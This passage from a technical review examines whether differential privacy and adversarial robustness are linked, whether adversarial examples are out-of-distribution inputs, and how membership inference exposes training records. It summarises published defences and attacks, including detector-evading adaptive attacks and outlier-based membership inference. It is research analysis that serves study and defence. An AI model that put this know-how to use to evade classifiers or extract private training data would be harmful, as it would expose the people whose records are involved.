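| Its input | A database S | An image x |
| Neighbouring inputs | Databases that differ in one record | Images within distance α |
| Its output | A trained model | A label |
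| Inputs covered | Every possible database | Images from the distribution, except a fraction γ, and their neighbours |

A proof that a training algorithm is private therefore gives no information about how robust the resulting classifier is. The last row also shows that the two definitions treat out-of-distribution inputs differently. Differential privacy has to hold for every database, including ones no hospital would ever collect, whereas this definition of robustness ignores starting images that have zero probability under the distribution.

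Two further details weaken the link to the attacks. An ordinary classifier always gives the same label for the same image, so the divergence between its outputs for two images is either zero or infinite, and the equivalence is informative only for classifiers that add randomness. The definition also compares M(x′) with M(x), not with the true label, so a classifier that labels every image "horse" is perfectly robust. It is also perfectly private if its designer chose the label without looking at the data.

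Pinot and colleagues conclude that when an application needs both properties, developers can treat the problems together "with the same tools". That is reasonable if it means using the same kind of noise and the same proofs, but developers would have to apply those tools separately to the training algorithm and to the classifier.

### Differential privacy for pixels

*Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues, 2018) had already applied differential privacy to the classifier. Its defence, PixelDP, treats an image as a database and each pixel as a row. If the classifier's output is differentially private with respect to the pixels, changing a few of them, or all of them slightly, can alter the output distribution only by a limited amount.

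PixelDP adds random noise inside the network, usually after the first layer. The noise must be larger to withstand larger changes to the input, or when the layers before it amplify changes more. If κ = 1, τ = 0.05 and the earlier layers do not amplify changes, withstanding a Euclidean change of 0.1 takes Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of about 0.25, for pixel values from 0 to 1. The guarantee also covers everything the network computes after the noise, because processing a private output cannot make it less private.

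To classify an image, the network runs many times with fresh noise and averages its confidence in each label. A permitted change to the image can reduce the leading label's average p₁ to no less than (p₁ − τ)/e^κ, and can raise a rival's average p₂ to no more than e^κ · p₂ + τ. The prediction is certain to survive if

p₁ > e^(2κ) · p₂ + (1 + e^κ) · τ

Suppose the averages are 0.90 and 0.05. In the worst case they become 0.31 and 0.19, so the label does not change. With averages of 0.80 and 0.10, the test fails, and an adversarial example may still exist. In practice, the averages come from a finite number of runs, so the certificate has a small probability of error, which more runs reduce.

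Lecuyer and colleagues applied this to a large network for ImageNet, a set of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Protecting the network against changes of Euclidean size 0.1 lowered its accuracy from 77.5% to 68.3%. Its predictions were both correct and certified against changes of up to 0.09 on 59% of test images. Certifying a prediction typically took 300 runs of the network and was about 42 times slower than an ordinary prediction. The certificates were much weaker for changes measured by maximum-coordinate distance.

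PixelDP does not protect the training data, because its networks learn with the original loss and the usual optimizer, which do not limit the effect of any one training record. Lecuyer and colleagues call their method "orthogonal" to private training. They note that private training need not produce a classifier with PixelDP's guarantee, and that training a PixelDP classifier does not make it private.

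Differential privacy and certified robustness have to be established separately, even in a model designed to provide both. In *Scalable Differential Privacy with Certified Robustness in Adversarial Learning*, Phan, Thai and colleagues (2020) add noise to inputs and hidden layers during training, so that the learned parameters are private with respect to the training records. They then derive a robustness certificate from the noise in the layers, using a separate proof.

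### Two classifiers that separate the sensitivities

The separation does not depend on any particular defence. Two invented classifiers show that a model can have either sensitivity without the other.

**A steep classifier that leaks nothing.** Each record contains two numbers, a and b. The number b is either 1 or −1 and determines the true label, which anyone looking at the record can see. In every natural record, a equals 0.01 times b. A designer who knows this sets the score to 1000a before seeing any data, and the classifier predicts "positive" when the score is above zero. Every natural record scores 10 or −10, so the classifier is always right on these records, with a confidence of 0.99995. Shifting a by 0.02 towards the other class reverses the sign of the score. The classifier is then wrong with the same confidence, because the true label depends on b, which has not changed. Every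 natural record therefore has an adversarial example within a distance of 0.02.

Yet F(S, x) is the same for every S, so the likelihood ratio for any record is exactly 1, membership advantage is 0, and differential privacy holds with κ = 0. This assumes that no training record influenced the score, even indirectly. Records would have influenced it indirectly if the designer had tried several formulas on the training set and kept the best. The designer must also know a and b from a source other than the training set. Bu and Zhang (2022) rely on the same principle in *Differentially Private Optimizers Can Learn Adversarially Robust Models*, where they note that only parameters learned from data need privacy protection.

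**A wide-margin classifier that reveals its members.** Suppose now that each record contains b and many other details, such as medical readings, so that no two people's records lie within a small distance r of each other. The classifier predicts the label from the sign of b. It reports a confidence of 0.99 if the query lies within r of a training record and 0.90 otherwise. Every natural record is at a distance of 1 from the decision boundary, so changing a record by less than 1 cannot alter its predicted label and therefore cannot produce an adversarial example.

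An attacker who answers "member" whenever the confidence exceeds 0.95 is always right, so the membership advantage is 1, even though every query is an unaltered record from the training distribution. If 1% of fresh records fell within r of a training record, the advantage would still be 0.99. This construction assumes that the classes are farther apart than the perturbation budget, that records are rarely very close together, and that the attacker can see confidences. An attacker who saw only the labels would learn nothing, because the labels do not depend on S.

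This classifier is sensitive to its input at the edge of each small region, where its confidence drops suddenly, but the attack does not need a sudden drop. If people's records are at least a distance of 1 apart, the confidence can fall evenly from 0.99 to 0.90 over that distance. Changing the input by 0.03 then changes the confidence by less than 0.003, and the attack works as well as before. A classifier could even report 0.99 for every query if one particular patient's record was in the training set, and 0.90 for every query if it was not. Its confidence would not respond to the input at all, but it would reveal that patient's membership.

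So neither sensitivity implies the other, and any theorem that derives one from the other must make further assumptions about the data or the training method. Real training methods might still link the two, for example if the model memorizes records in ways that make it less smooth around them. One way to look for such a link is to reduce training-set sensitivity and measure whether robustness changes.

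### What private training does to robustness

The standard method of private training is DP-SGD, differentially private stochastic gradient descent. Ordinary training computes one adjustment to the parameters from each small batch of records. DP-SGD computes a separate adjustment for each record and shortens any that exceeds a fixed length, the clipping bound. It then sums the adjustments, adds random noise, and updates the parameters. Clipping limits how much one record can affect the update, and the noise hides the effect that remains. Neither step is meant to make the model less sensitive to its inputs.

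Early experiments suggested that private training makes a network more sensitive to its input. Tursynbek, Petiushko and Oseledets (2020), in *Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy*, trained the same small network on handwritten digits with and without DP-SGD. Without an attack, the private network was 2.6 percentage points less accurate. Under a projected gradient descent attack that could change each pixel by at most 0.1, it labelled 61% of images correctly, compared with 80% for the ordinary network. The private network's decision boundary was about 15% closer to the test images on average. It was also less accurate under changes not chosen by an attacker, such as brightening, where its accuracy was 28%, compared with 97% for the ordinary network.

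In some of their settings, however, private networks with a large clipping bound, and therefore a lot of noise, seemed to resist strong single-step attacks better. Boenisch, Sperl and Böttinger (2021), in *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy*, suspected gradient masking, in which a model's gradients become uninformative, so that an attack that follows them gets stuck even though adversarial examples are nearby. On one network with high noise and a large clipping bound, the success rate of projected gradient descent levelled off below 100% after about ten steps. On a second network there was no such plateau, and every private version was easier to attack than the ordinary one. They also used an attack that needs only the predicted labels, and concluded that the private models were no more robust than ordinary ones.

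Bu and Zhang then showed how much robustness depends on the training settings. The clipping bound and the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, do not affect the privacy budget, so developers can change both without weakening the guarantee. The table gives the percentage of CIFAR-10 images that their models labelled correctly under projected gradient descent, for different maximum-coordinate budgets. All the private models have κ = 2.

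| Training | Settings chosen for | No attack | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private | Accuracy | 92.9 | 33.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Private | Robustness | 89.7 | 81.1 | 68.9 | 39.6 |
| Ordinary | Accuracy | 94.6 | 59.6 | 16.0 | 0.0 |
| Ordinary | Robustness | 94.3 | 79.8 | 53.6 | 8.1 |
| Private and adversarial | Robustness | 90.5 | 83.8 | 75.6 | 53.6 |
| Ordinary and adversarial | Robustness | 93.4 | 89.1 | 83.1 | 67.0 |

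At a perturbation budget of 4/255, two models with the same privacy guarantee score 0.2% and 68.9%. Limiting a model's sensitivity to its training set apparently puts almost no limit on its sensitivity to the input. However, the guarantee is only an upper limit on leakage, so the two models may have leaked different amounts. The private model is less robust than an ordinarily trained one when both are tuned for accuracy, but more robust when both are tuned for robustness. With adversarial training added, the ordinary model is again more robust at every budget.

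Bu and Zhang attribute the private models' robustness to clipping. They analyse a linear classifier for two classes, one more spread out than the other, in which training adjusts only the position of the boundary. In ordinary training, the spread-out class has more influence on the boundary, which moves to the most accurate position. If clipping gives every record equal influence, the boundary can end up in a less accurate but more robust position. Models trained with clipping but no noise, which have no privacy guarantee, could also match or exceed the robustness of ordinary ones, so the gain seems to be a side effect of clipping rather than a consequence of privacy. Tursynbek and colleagues had found that tighter clipping made networks less robust, probably because they kept the learning rate fixed, so tighter clipping also made the updates smaller.

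The results in the table come from a favourable setting, in which training adjusted only the last, linear layer of a network that had already learned its features from public images. When Bu and Zhang trained whole networks on photographs of faces, without tuning them for robustness, accuracy at a budget of 4/255 was practically zero with or without privacy. They also checked the CIFAR-10 results with other attacks, but all of these follow gradients, the weakness Boenisch and colleagues had warned about. However, the robust private model's accuracy falls to 1.2% at a budget of 16/255, and it would probably have stayed higher if the gradients were masked.

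Later theory gives a reason to expect some damage from noise. Xu and Chen (2026), in *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks*, derive an upper bound on the adversarial loss of a small network trained with DP-SGD. One term in the bound grows with the amount of noise, the attacker's budget and the square root of the number of training steps. Noise leaves random components in the network's weights that are unrelated to the classes but that an attacker can exploit. However, a rising upper bound does not prove that the loss itself rises, and in their simulations the loss rose only for some groups of data.

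Researchers also disagree about whether one model can have both protections without unacceptable drawbacks. *DeMem* (2024) reports that adding differential privacy directly to adversarial training reduces accuracy so much that the model becomes unusable, but acknowledges that nobody has proved the conflict inevitable. Bu and Zhang's private, adversarially trained model kept 90.5% accuracy, probably because it used features from public images. In experiments reported in *Differentially Private and Adversarially Robust Machine Learning* (2024), the combination protected training data about as well as private training alone, although a formal analysis was still missing. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) points to a practical obstacle: DP-SGD needs a separate gradient for each record, while adversarial training creates several altered versions of each record and computes gradients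 over them in a batch.

### Papernot's three questions

In the 2018 talk quoted earlier, Papernot cited differential privacy as an example of a guarantee that is both intuitive and rigorous. Papernot asked what a similar framework for security would need to guarantee, which attackers it should cover, and what kinds of data it should apply to.

Differential privacy is a property of the algorithm alone. Papernot suspected that a security guarantee might also have to take the data into account, because a robust model is probably harder to train when no straight line separates the classes. The two invented classifiers support this, since the steep classifier is private whatever the data look like, while the wide-margin classifier is robust only because its classes are far apart. Pinot and colleagues also include the data, by defining robustness over a distribution of inputs, but this is a choice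 of definition and doesn't settle what a developer could guarantee before seeing the data.

Papernot also asked whether one framework should cover attackers who interfere with training and attackers who act when the model is in use. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) partly answers this question by showing that a single guarantee can cover both when the attack is on integrity. It uses differential privacy to certify predictions against an attacker who tampers with the training data and later alters the input, so both arguments of F(S, x) can change. However, the certificate protects the prediction, which a membership attacker does not try to change.

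It is still unclear how to define robustness for every kind of data. Researchers usually limit how much an attacker can change an input by using distances between pixel values, which make little sense outside images. Pinot and colleagues' definition works with any distance, and Lecuyer and colleagues suggest that PixelDP could work with word frequencies. Researchers still have to choose a distance under which small changes preserve the true label. This is difficult for text, since adding the word "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence. Differential privacy avoids the problem because its distance is the number of records that differ, which can be counted whether the records contain photographs, emails or blood tests.

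## Whether adversarial examples are out-of-distribution inputs

The common-cause argument assumes that an adversarial example, such as an altered road sign, is out-of-distribution, but the sign could be an ordinary input, a rare one, or one that would never occur without an attacker. *Out-of-Distribution Data* (2024), a survey, calls such data "an acquaintance of adversarial examples" in its subtitle, but how closely the two are related depends on what "out-of-distribution" means.

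### Four meanings of "out-of-distribution"

Researchers use the term in at least four senses.

- A low-density input is improbable under the training distribution. Any exact image has a probability of practically zero, so the comparison uses probability density, which is probability per unit of volume around the input.
- An off-surface input lies away from the thin region where natural data concentrate. Most random arrangements of pixels look like static, and natural images seem to occupy a curved surface, or manifold, with far fewer dimensions than an image has pixels.
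- A foreign input comes from another source or shows something that none of the labels fits, such as a house number sent to a classifier of animals and vehicles.
- An unseen input is merely absent from the training sample.

Some of these overlap. *Temporal Alignment Guidance* (2025), a paper on image generators, defines the surface as all points whose density exceeds a threshold, so "off-surface" and "low-density" mean the same thing. Under the usual geometric definition they differ, because a rare but genuine patient record is on the surface but in a low-density part of it.

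A new adversarial example is almost always out-of-distribution in the sense that it was not in the training data, but so is nearly every other input. *Score-based Membership Inference on Diffusion Models* (2025) shows that unseen inputs can be very different from inputs off the data surface. Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise, denoise unseen natural images a little less precisely than memorized training images. This raises the membership inference attack's statistic moderately, whereas the statistic diverges for inputs off the surface.

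Adversarial examples are not foreign either, at least in the sense that matters for classification. *GIT* (2023) explains that researchers normally test outlier detectors on outliers from a different dataset, and it treats adversarial examples as a separate category. Papernot's nearsighted patient is foreign to the insurer's model because none of the three labels is right, but "stop sign" is still the right label for an altered stop sign. A model can react to the fact that an attacker altered the sign only if the changes leave a trace.

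### How much a small change affects density

A simple model of the data shows how faint the trace can be. Suppose that natural inputs follow a standard Gaussian distribution in 3,072 dimensions, the number of colour values in a CIFAR-10 photograph. Every coordinate varies independently around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and the log-density of a point x is

ln p(x) = −‖x‖²/2 + constant

The squared length ‖x‖² is a sum of 3,072 terms, each with a variance of 2. The log-density of natural points therefore has a standard deviation of √(2 × 3,072)/2, or about 39.

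Now let an attacker move every coordinate up or down by 0.03, in a pattern δ chosen independently of x. The log-density changes by

ln p(x + δ) − ln p(x) = −x·δ − ‖δ‖²/2

Since ‖δ‖² is 3,072 × 0.03², or 2.76, the last term lowers the log-density by 1.38. The term x·δ averages zero and has a standard deviation of 1.66. The total shift is typically 1 to 3 units, and about one altered point in five has a higher density than the original. A test that flags the least probable 5% of natural points would flag about 5.4% of the altered ones.

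The result depends on three assumptions, one of which is the scale. Colour values in CIFAR-10 have a standard deviation of roughly a quarter of their range, so the usual perturbation budget of 8/255 is about 0.125 in this model's units. The average shift is then 24 units, still less than the natural spread, and the test would flag about 15% of altered images.

Another assumption is that the change does not depend on the point. An attacker who moved every coordinate away from zero by 0.03 would lower the log-density by about 75 units, and one who moved every coordinate towards zero would raise it by about 72. An attacker who knows about the test can move some coordinates away from zero and others towards it so that the effects on the log-density cancel.

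The most important assumption is that the data vary equally in all directions. If half the coordinates had a standard deviation of 0.01, the natural spread of the log-density would still be 39, but a change of 0.03 would be three standard deviations in each of those 1,536 coordinates. The log-density would fall by about 6,900 units, and the test would catch every altered point. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to be similar, so real images are somewhere between these two cases, and experiments are needed to show whether a density test works on them.

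### Early evidence from detection

Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017), in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, gave an argument and a test for the view that adversarial examples are outliers. They argued that if the adversarial examples of a class followed the distribution the model had learned for that class, the model would classify them correctly. They also held that these examples agree with the real distribution of the class, because each still belongs to it. Their argument is therefore that adversarial examples fall outside the learned distribution, which is a weaker claim than that they are improbable in the world.

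One study tested whether adversarial examples come from the same distribution as training data by comparing a batch of each. Its statistic, the maximum mean discrepancy, is the largest difference between the two batches' averages over many smooth functions. An attack counted as confidently detected only if all 200 repetitions of the test rejected the hypothesis of a single distribution. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, 50 images from the fast gradient sign method were enough. An attack that changed a few pixels per image required 100. An attack on decision trees, which changed one pixel on average, went undetected even in batches of 500.

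Batches can differ without any one image being unusual. In the Gaussian model above, the average log-density of 3,200 altered points would be two standard errors below the natural average, but hardly any single point would stand out. A batch of only the natural test images that a classifier gets wrong could also fail the test. Grosse and colleagues' measurements suggest that the statistic is sensitive to alteration in general, since blurring the digits changed it more than any of their attacks did.

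A classifier can be trained to detect individual adversarial images by giving it an extra output class for them. On MNIST, this method caught more than 99% of fast gradient sign images and 84% of images from an attack that changes only a few pixels.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, proposed a single score for detecting both foreign inputs and adversarial examples. The score measures how far an input's features are from those of the training data. The features f(x) are the numbers that a layer of the network computes from the image x.

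1. Run the training images through the finished classifier and average the features of each class c to obtain a class mean μ_c.
2. Pool the deviations from these means into one covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each feature varies and which features vary together.
3. For a new image, compute the squared Mahalanobis distance to each class, (f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c), and take the smallest. The score is the negative of this number.
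4. Change the image very slightly in the direction that raises the score, and compute the score again. Lee and colleagues found that this separates normal from abnormal inputs more clearly.
5. Do the same at several layers and add up the scores, with weights fitted on examples of normal and abnormal inputs.

Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ gives more weight to deviations in directions where the training data vary less. For example, if two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 0.1, a deviation of 0.5 adds 0.25 to the squared distance in the first feature and 25 in the second. The score amounts to a log-density under Gaussian distributions fitted to the features.

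Lee and colleagues set the threshold so that the detector accepted 95% of normal images. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, the detector rejected 96% of house-number photographs, while a rule based on the network's own confidence rejected 32%. For adversarial examples, they report the probability that the detector scores a random normal image higher than a random adversarial one, which would be 50% for a detector that guessed at random. That probability was 99.9% for the fast gradient sign method and 91.6% for DeepFool, which changes images less.

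Their best evidence that adversarial examples and foreign inputs share a property comes from fitting the detector's weights on fast gradient sign images and then testing it on foreign images. The detector rejected 98% of photographs from a collection of scenes and 76% of the house numbers. But on a network trained on 100 classes instead of ten, it rejected only 42% of the house numbers, so weights that suit adversarial examples do not always suit foreign inputs.

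### Attackers who know about the detector

Grosse and colleagues had attacked the extra-class classifier directly, but only with fairly weak methods. The attacks in Lee and colleagues' tests ignored the detector. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, had already examined ten earlier detectors, including those of Grosse and colleagues, and defeated every one. They first assumed an attacker who is unaware of the detector but uses a stronger attack, which searches for the smallest change that produces a chosen label. On MNIST, the maximum mean discrepancy test could not distinguish 100 of the resulting images from natural ones, and on CIFAR-10 it failed even with 10,000.

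Another of the ten detectors estimates the density of an image's features in the network's last hidden layer and rejects images with low density. On CIFAR-10, Carlini and Wagner found that 80% of the adversarial examples had a higher estimated density than the images they came from, so at least in that feature space, most of them were not low-density inputs.

A third detector relied on principal components, the directions in which a dataset varies, ordered from most variation to least. The last components contributed much more to adversarial digits than to natural ones. Carlini and Wagner traced this to the borders of MNIST images, where natural pixels are almost always zero and typical attacks make them slightly positive. The difference disappeared on CIFAR-10, whose images have no such borders. Even on MNIST, attackers could leave the last components unchanged and still find adversarial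 examples.

They then considered attackers who know the detector and add its output to the loss they minimize. On MNIST, the extra output class caught 98.5% of adversarial examples from an unaware attacker, but an informed attacker succeeded every time with changes only 10% larger on average. Evading the density detector on MNIST took changes nearly twice as large, which people might begin to notice. The most resistant detector ran the network repeatedly with random units switched off and checked whether its outputs disagreed. It forced changes five times as large on CIFAR-10, but these were still imperceptible.

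These results are compatible with the finding that attackers who ignore detection often produce unusual features. But those features do not cause the wrong label, since Carlini and Wagner's informed attackers removed them and kept the label wrong.

### Adversarial examples on and off the surface

The detectors used pixels or features to approximate distance from the data. Researchers obtained more direct evidence when they could describe the surface on which the data lie. *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018) points out that many directions lead off a low-dimensional surface in a high-dimensional space. A decision boundary can separate the classes well on the surface and still misclassify points just off it.

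In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) tested whether adversarial examples are out-of-distribution using images they generated by randomly shifting, shearing, scaling and rotating the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts. The images this process could produce form a surface, and for any adversarial example they could search for the nearest image on it. That image was almost always the original letter, so the distance to the surface nearly equalled the size of the attacker's change. This means the changes left the surface almost at a right angle. They found the same on real handwritten characters, where they had to approximate the surface from nearby images.

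Ordinary adversarial examples are therefore mostly off-surface inputs, at least on simple images, but leaving the surface may not be what makes them effective. Random noise also leaves the surface nearly at a right angle. With the font and letter fixed, the surface has six dimensions and the images have 784 pixels, so on average less than 1% of the squared length of a random change lies along the surface. Yet classifiers tolerate far more random noise than adversarial change, as Szegedy and colleagues found on handwritten digits.

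Stutz and colleagues also searched for adversarial examples on the surface. They altered the settings from which the generator produced the image, such as a letter's rotation, rather than the pixels, and did not change which letter it was. For real data, they trained a separate generator for each class. The resulting images differ from the originals in meaningful ways, such as an 8 losing its tail. These adversarial examples were much harder to find than ordinary ones, but they existed on every dataset tested.

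The two kinds of adversarial example also responded differently to more training data. As the number of training images rose from 250 to 40,000, the classifiers made fewer errors on fresh images, and on-surface attacks succeeded less often. The success rate of ordinary, off-surface attacks barely changed. Stutz and colleagues conclude that on-surface adversarial examples are generalization errors, the mistakes that any classifier makes on some fresh inputs. Off-surface examples seem to need another explanation.

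For real images, the surface can only be approximated, so some examples thought to be on it could be slightly off it. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) avoided this problem with an artificial task. The data lie on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3, and the classifier has to tell which sphere a point is on. Every point on a sphere has the same probability density. After training on 50 million points, a network made no errors on 20 million random ones.

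They then ran projected gradient descent, moving the point back onto its sphere after every step, and still found errors. On the inner sphere, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error was 0.18, while the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart. These adversarial examples were still on the sphere, and not on a less probable part of it.

Gilmer and colleagues proved that such errors are unavoidable for any imperfect model of the inner sphere. If a model misclassifies a share μ of that sphere in n dimensions, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

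Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the corresponding number of standard deviations of a normal distribution. With n = 500, an error rate of 1% gives a distance of 0.10. Reducing the error rate to one in a million only raises it to 0.21. In high dimensions, a tiny set of errors can be close to almost every point.

Real images are less symmetrical, and Gilmer and colleagues caution against applying the theorem to them. For MNIST, they constructed a set containing 1% of the images, and the average distance from an image to this set was 6.6. For a real network with an error rate of 0.7%, the average distance from an image to an error was 1.3. The errors were much closer than geometry required, so something about how networks learn must also contribute.

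### Training on adversarial examples with the wrong labels

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) propose that networks learn patterns that are useful but fragile. They define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number. With labels y of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if y·f(x) is positive on average over the distribution. It is robust if this average stays positive when an attacker makes the worst permitted change to each input. A useful feature that fails this test is non-robust. The number a in the steep classifier of the previous section is an example. It predicts the label perfectly on natural records, but a change of 0.02 reverses that prediction.

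To test whether attacks exploit such features, they took a training image, such as a dog, and chose a target class, such as cat. They altered the image slightly until an ordinary classifier labelled it "cat", then stored it with that label in a new training set. A person would still see a dog, so the whole set looks mislabelled. They trained a new classifier on this set and tested it on normal, correctly labelled images. The table shows the share of test images it labelled correctly. For ImageNet, they used a small number of broad classes.

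| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, target class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, target class fixed by the original class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The bottom row is the harder test because if every dog in the training set is labeled "cat", a classifier that relies on visible shapes will call the test dogs cats and be wrong almost every time. A classifier that reaches 43.7% must have learned from the small changes, and what it learned must also apply to natural photographs.

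This result counts against the common-cause argument, which says that attackers query models on inputs where training does not constrain the models' behaviour. The first classifier responded to the altered dog with a rule that works on real cats. If the changes had only exploited arbitrary behaviour in regions the training data did not cover, the second classifier would have learned nothing useful.

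The finding is consistent with that of Stutz and colleagues. In the steep classifier's natural records, a always has the same sign as b. An attacker who submits a = −0.01 with b = 1 combines two values that are each common but never occur together in natural records. The record is off the surface, but the classifier still relies on a correlation that holds for every natural record. A dog with fine patterns typical of cats would be similar.

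Ilyas and colleagues also made a training set whose images kept mainly the features that an adversarially trained network used. Ordinary training on these images produced a fairly robust classifier, so vulnerability to adversarial examples depends partly on which features the training data contain.

They do not claim that every adversarial example works this way. They cite Nakkiran, who constructed adversarial examples from which a new classifier learns nothing useful, and Goh, who found that visible features can account for a small part of the accuracy when targets are random. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) instead attributes the phenomenon to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons.

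### Detection and joint robustness in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still build detectors on the idea that attacks change images in detectable ways. *FeatureLens* (2025) trains small classifiers on 51 measurements of an image's frequencies, gradients, edges and textures, and reports that the classifiers generalize across attacks. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) argues that the Mahalanobis detector works because adversarial changes tend to push images off the surface formed by natural images. For typical attacks, this agrees with Stutz and colleagues' measurements.

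Attackers who know about the detector can still evade it. In medical imaging, *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes the Mahalanobis detector as good against typical attacks but vulnerable to adaptive ones, which are designed with the detector in mind. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) studies the reverse of the usual attack, in which the attacker changes an image a great deal while keeping the model's label the same. The Mahalanobis detector caught all of these images when the attacker ignored it, but none when the attacker added the feature distance to the objective, although the changes were just as large. The attack also evaded a detector fitted on separate data, so the attacker only had to know what kind of detector was in use. If images so far from the originals can have normal features, a normal feature distance is poor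 evidence that an image is natural.

Testing has become stricter as a result. *USAD* (2026) tests its statistical detector against an attacker who has full access to both the classifier and the detector, and who maximizes the classifier's loss minus the detector's statistic. *GeoDetect* (2026), which covers models that combine images and text, uses a similar attacker who knows the method but not the specific clean images it uses as a reference. *Learning to Verify* (2026) warns that, against a fully informed attacker, detecting adversarial examples can be as hard as classifying them correctly.

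Another line of work seeks joint robustness, the ability to detect out-of-distribution images even after an attacker has altered them. *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2025) criticizes earlier detectors for treating adversarial examples as out-of-distribution. A car that rejects an altered stop sign as an unknown object avoids a wrong label but still fails to recognize the sign. The paper also notes that attacks on either in-distribution or out-of-distribution images significantly reduce detectors' accuracy, and it uses a form of adversarial training to counter them. *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (2026) addresses the same problem. Since attackers can alter both kinds of image, being out-of-distribution and being adversarially altered are separate properties, and an input can have either, both or neither.

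### Which senses the premise can use

| Sense | Typical adversarial examples | Necessary for an adversarial example? |
|---|---|---|
| Low-density | Sometimes, depending on the data and on whether density refers to pixels or features | No: on the spheres, all points have equal density |
| Off-surface | Usually, in the image sets where researchers have measured it | No: errors also exist on the surface |
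| Foreign | No, since the true label still applies | No |
| Unseen | Yes, like nearly every input in use | Practically yes, but this does not explain the error |

The premise is most defensible when it is limited to typical attacks and "out-of-distribution" is used in the off-surface sense. An attacker who may change any pixel will usually leave the surface, because most directions lead off it and errors are easier to find there. Even then, Ilyas and colleagues' experiment counts against the further claim that training leaves the model's behaviour off the surface undetermined. The off-surface sense is also the hardest to extend to membership inference, because the attacker in the hospital example submits a real patient's record unaltered.

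## Whether membership inference depends on out-of-distribution inputs

A real patient's record lies on the natural data manifold, but it could still be a rare case or come from another hospital. Whether either possibility helps the attacker depends partly on how researchers define and test the attack.

### What the standard game rules out

In Yeom and colleagues' game, members and non-members come from the same distribution, so an outlier detector would flag equal shares of both. An attack can therefore succeed only by exploiting how training on a record changes the model.

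Members and non-members can both still include unusual records, and the model may reveal more about those. Some researchers also depart from the membership inference game deliberately, by querying the model on another population, and others do so by accident, when they collect members and non-members from different sources.

The attacker usually needs data from the training distribution too, to train shadow models. Carlini and colleagues tested an attack without such data, on a target model trained on CIFAR-10. They trained the shadow models on ImageNet photographs of the same ten kinds of object. The attack then found fewer members at low false positive rates, but its AUC (area under the curve) was much higher, which they left unexplained. AUC is the probability that an attack scores a random member above a random non-member, so 0.5 is guessing. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Membership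 Inference Attacks as Privacy Tools*, swapped the two data sources and tried four attacks, all of which had an AUC between 0.49 and 0.51. A mismatch between the attacker's data and the target's seems mostly to weaken the attack.

### Outliers in the training set

To find out why some records are easier to identify than others, Carlini and colleagues added 1,000 unusual images to the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. They trained shadow models on the enlarged set, some with a given image and some without it, as in their likelihood-ratio attack. For each added image they computed a separation score:

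d = |μ_in − μ_out| / (σ_in + σ_out)

Here μ_in and σ_in are the average and standard deviation of the model's output for the image when it was in the training set, and μ_out and σ_out are the same quantities when it was not. If both sets of outputs are normally distributed, an attacker can place a threshold d standard deviations from each average. With d = 3, the threshold would correctly identify 99.9% of members and wrongly flag 0.1% of non-members. In the earlier two-input example, the first record has a score of 1 and the second a score of 0.2.

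Scores for ordinary CIFAR-10 images clustered tightly around zero. Correctly labelled ImageNet photographs of the same ten classes scored somewhat higher on average. CIFAR-100 photographs with random labels, which show objects outside the ten classes, scored higher still. CIFAR-10 test images with random labels scored highest.

This order does not match how unusual the pictures are. A CIFAR-10 test image is an ordinary input, and only its combination with a wrong label is out-of-distribution. The CIFAR-100 pictures are foreign to the classifier, yet they were less exposed than the mislabelled ones. Carlini and colleagues explain that a model is not confident about the label of a foreign picture unless it has trained on it. Training on a mislabelled horse, however, must overturn a confident prediction.

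Suppose a picture of a castle and a clear picture of a horse are both mislabelled "ship", and training on either one raises the model's confidence in that label to 0.9. Without that training, the confidence might be 0.1 for the castle and 0.001 for the horse. On the rescaled measure ln(p/(1 − p)), training moves the castle from −2.2 to 2.2 and the horse from −6.9 to 2.2. An attacker can therefore detect the horse's membership more easily, even though its pixels are more typical.

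The experiment compares each image with itself, in models trained with and without it, so the separation must come from training and not from a difference between two groups of images. The added images are artificial, but an earlier attack by Long and colleagues suggests that natural outliers are vulnerable too. Carlini and colleagues' version of this attack makes confident guesses only about the 10% of records farthest from their nearest neighbour in the network's feature space. On CIFAR-10 its average accuracy was only 53.5%, but at a false-positive rate of 0.1% it found 2.2% of members, compared with 0.3% for the shadow-model attack of Shokri and colleagues.

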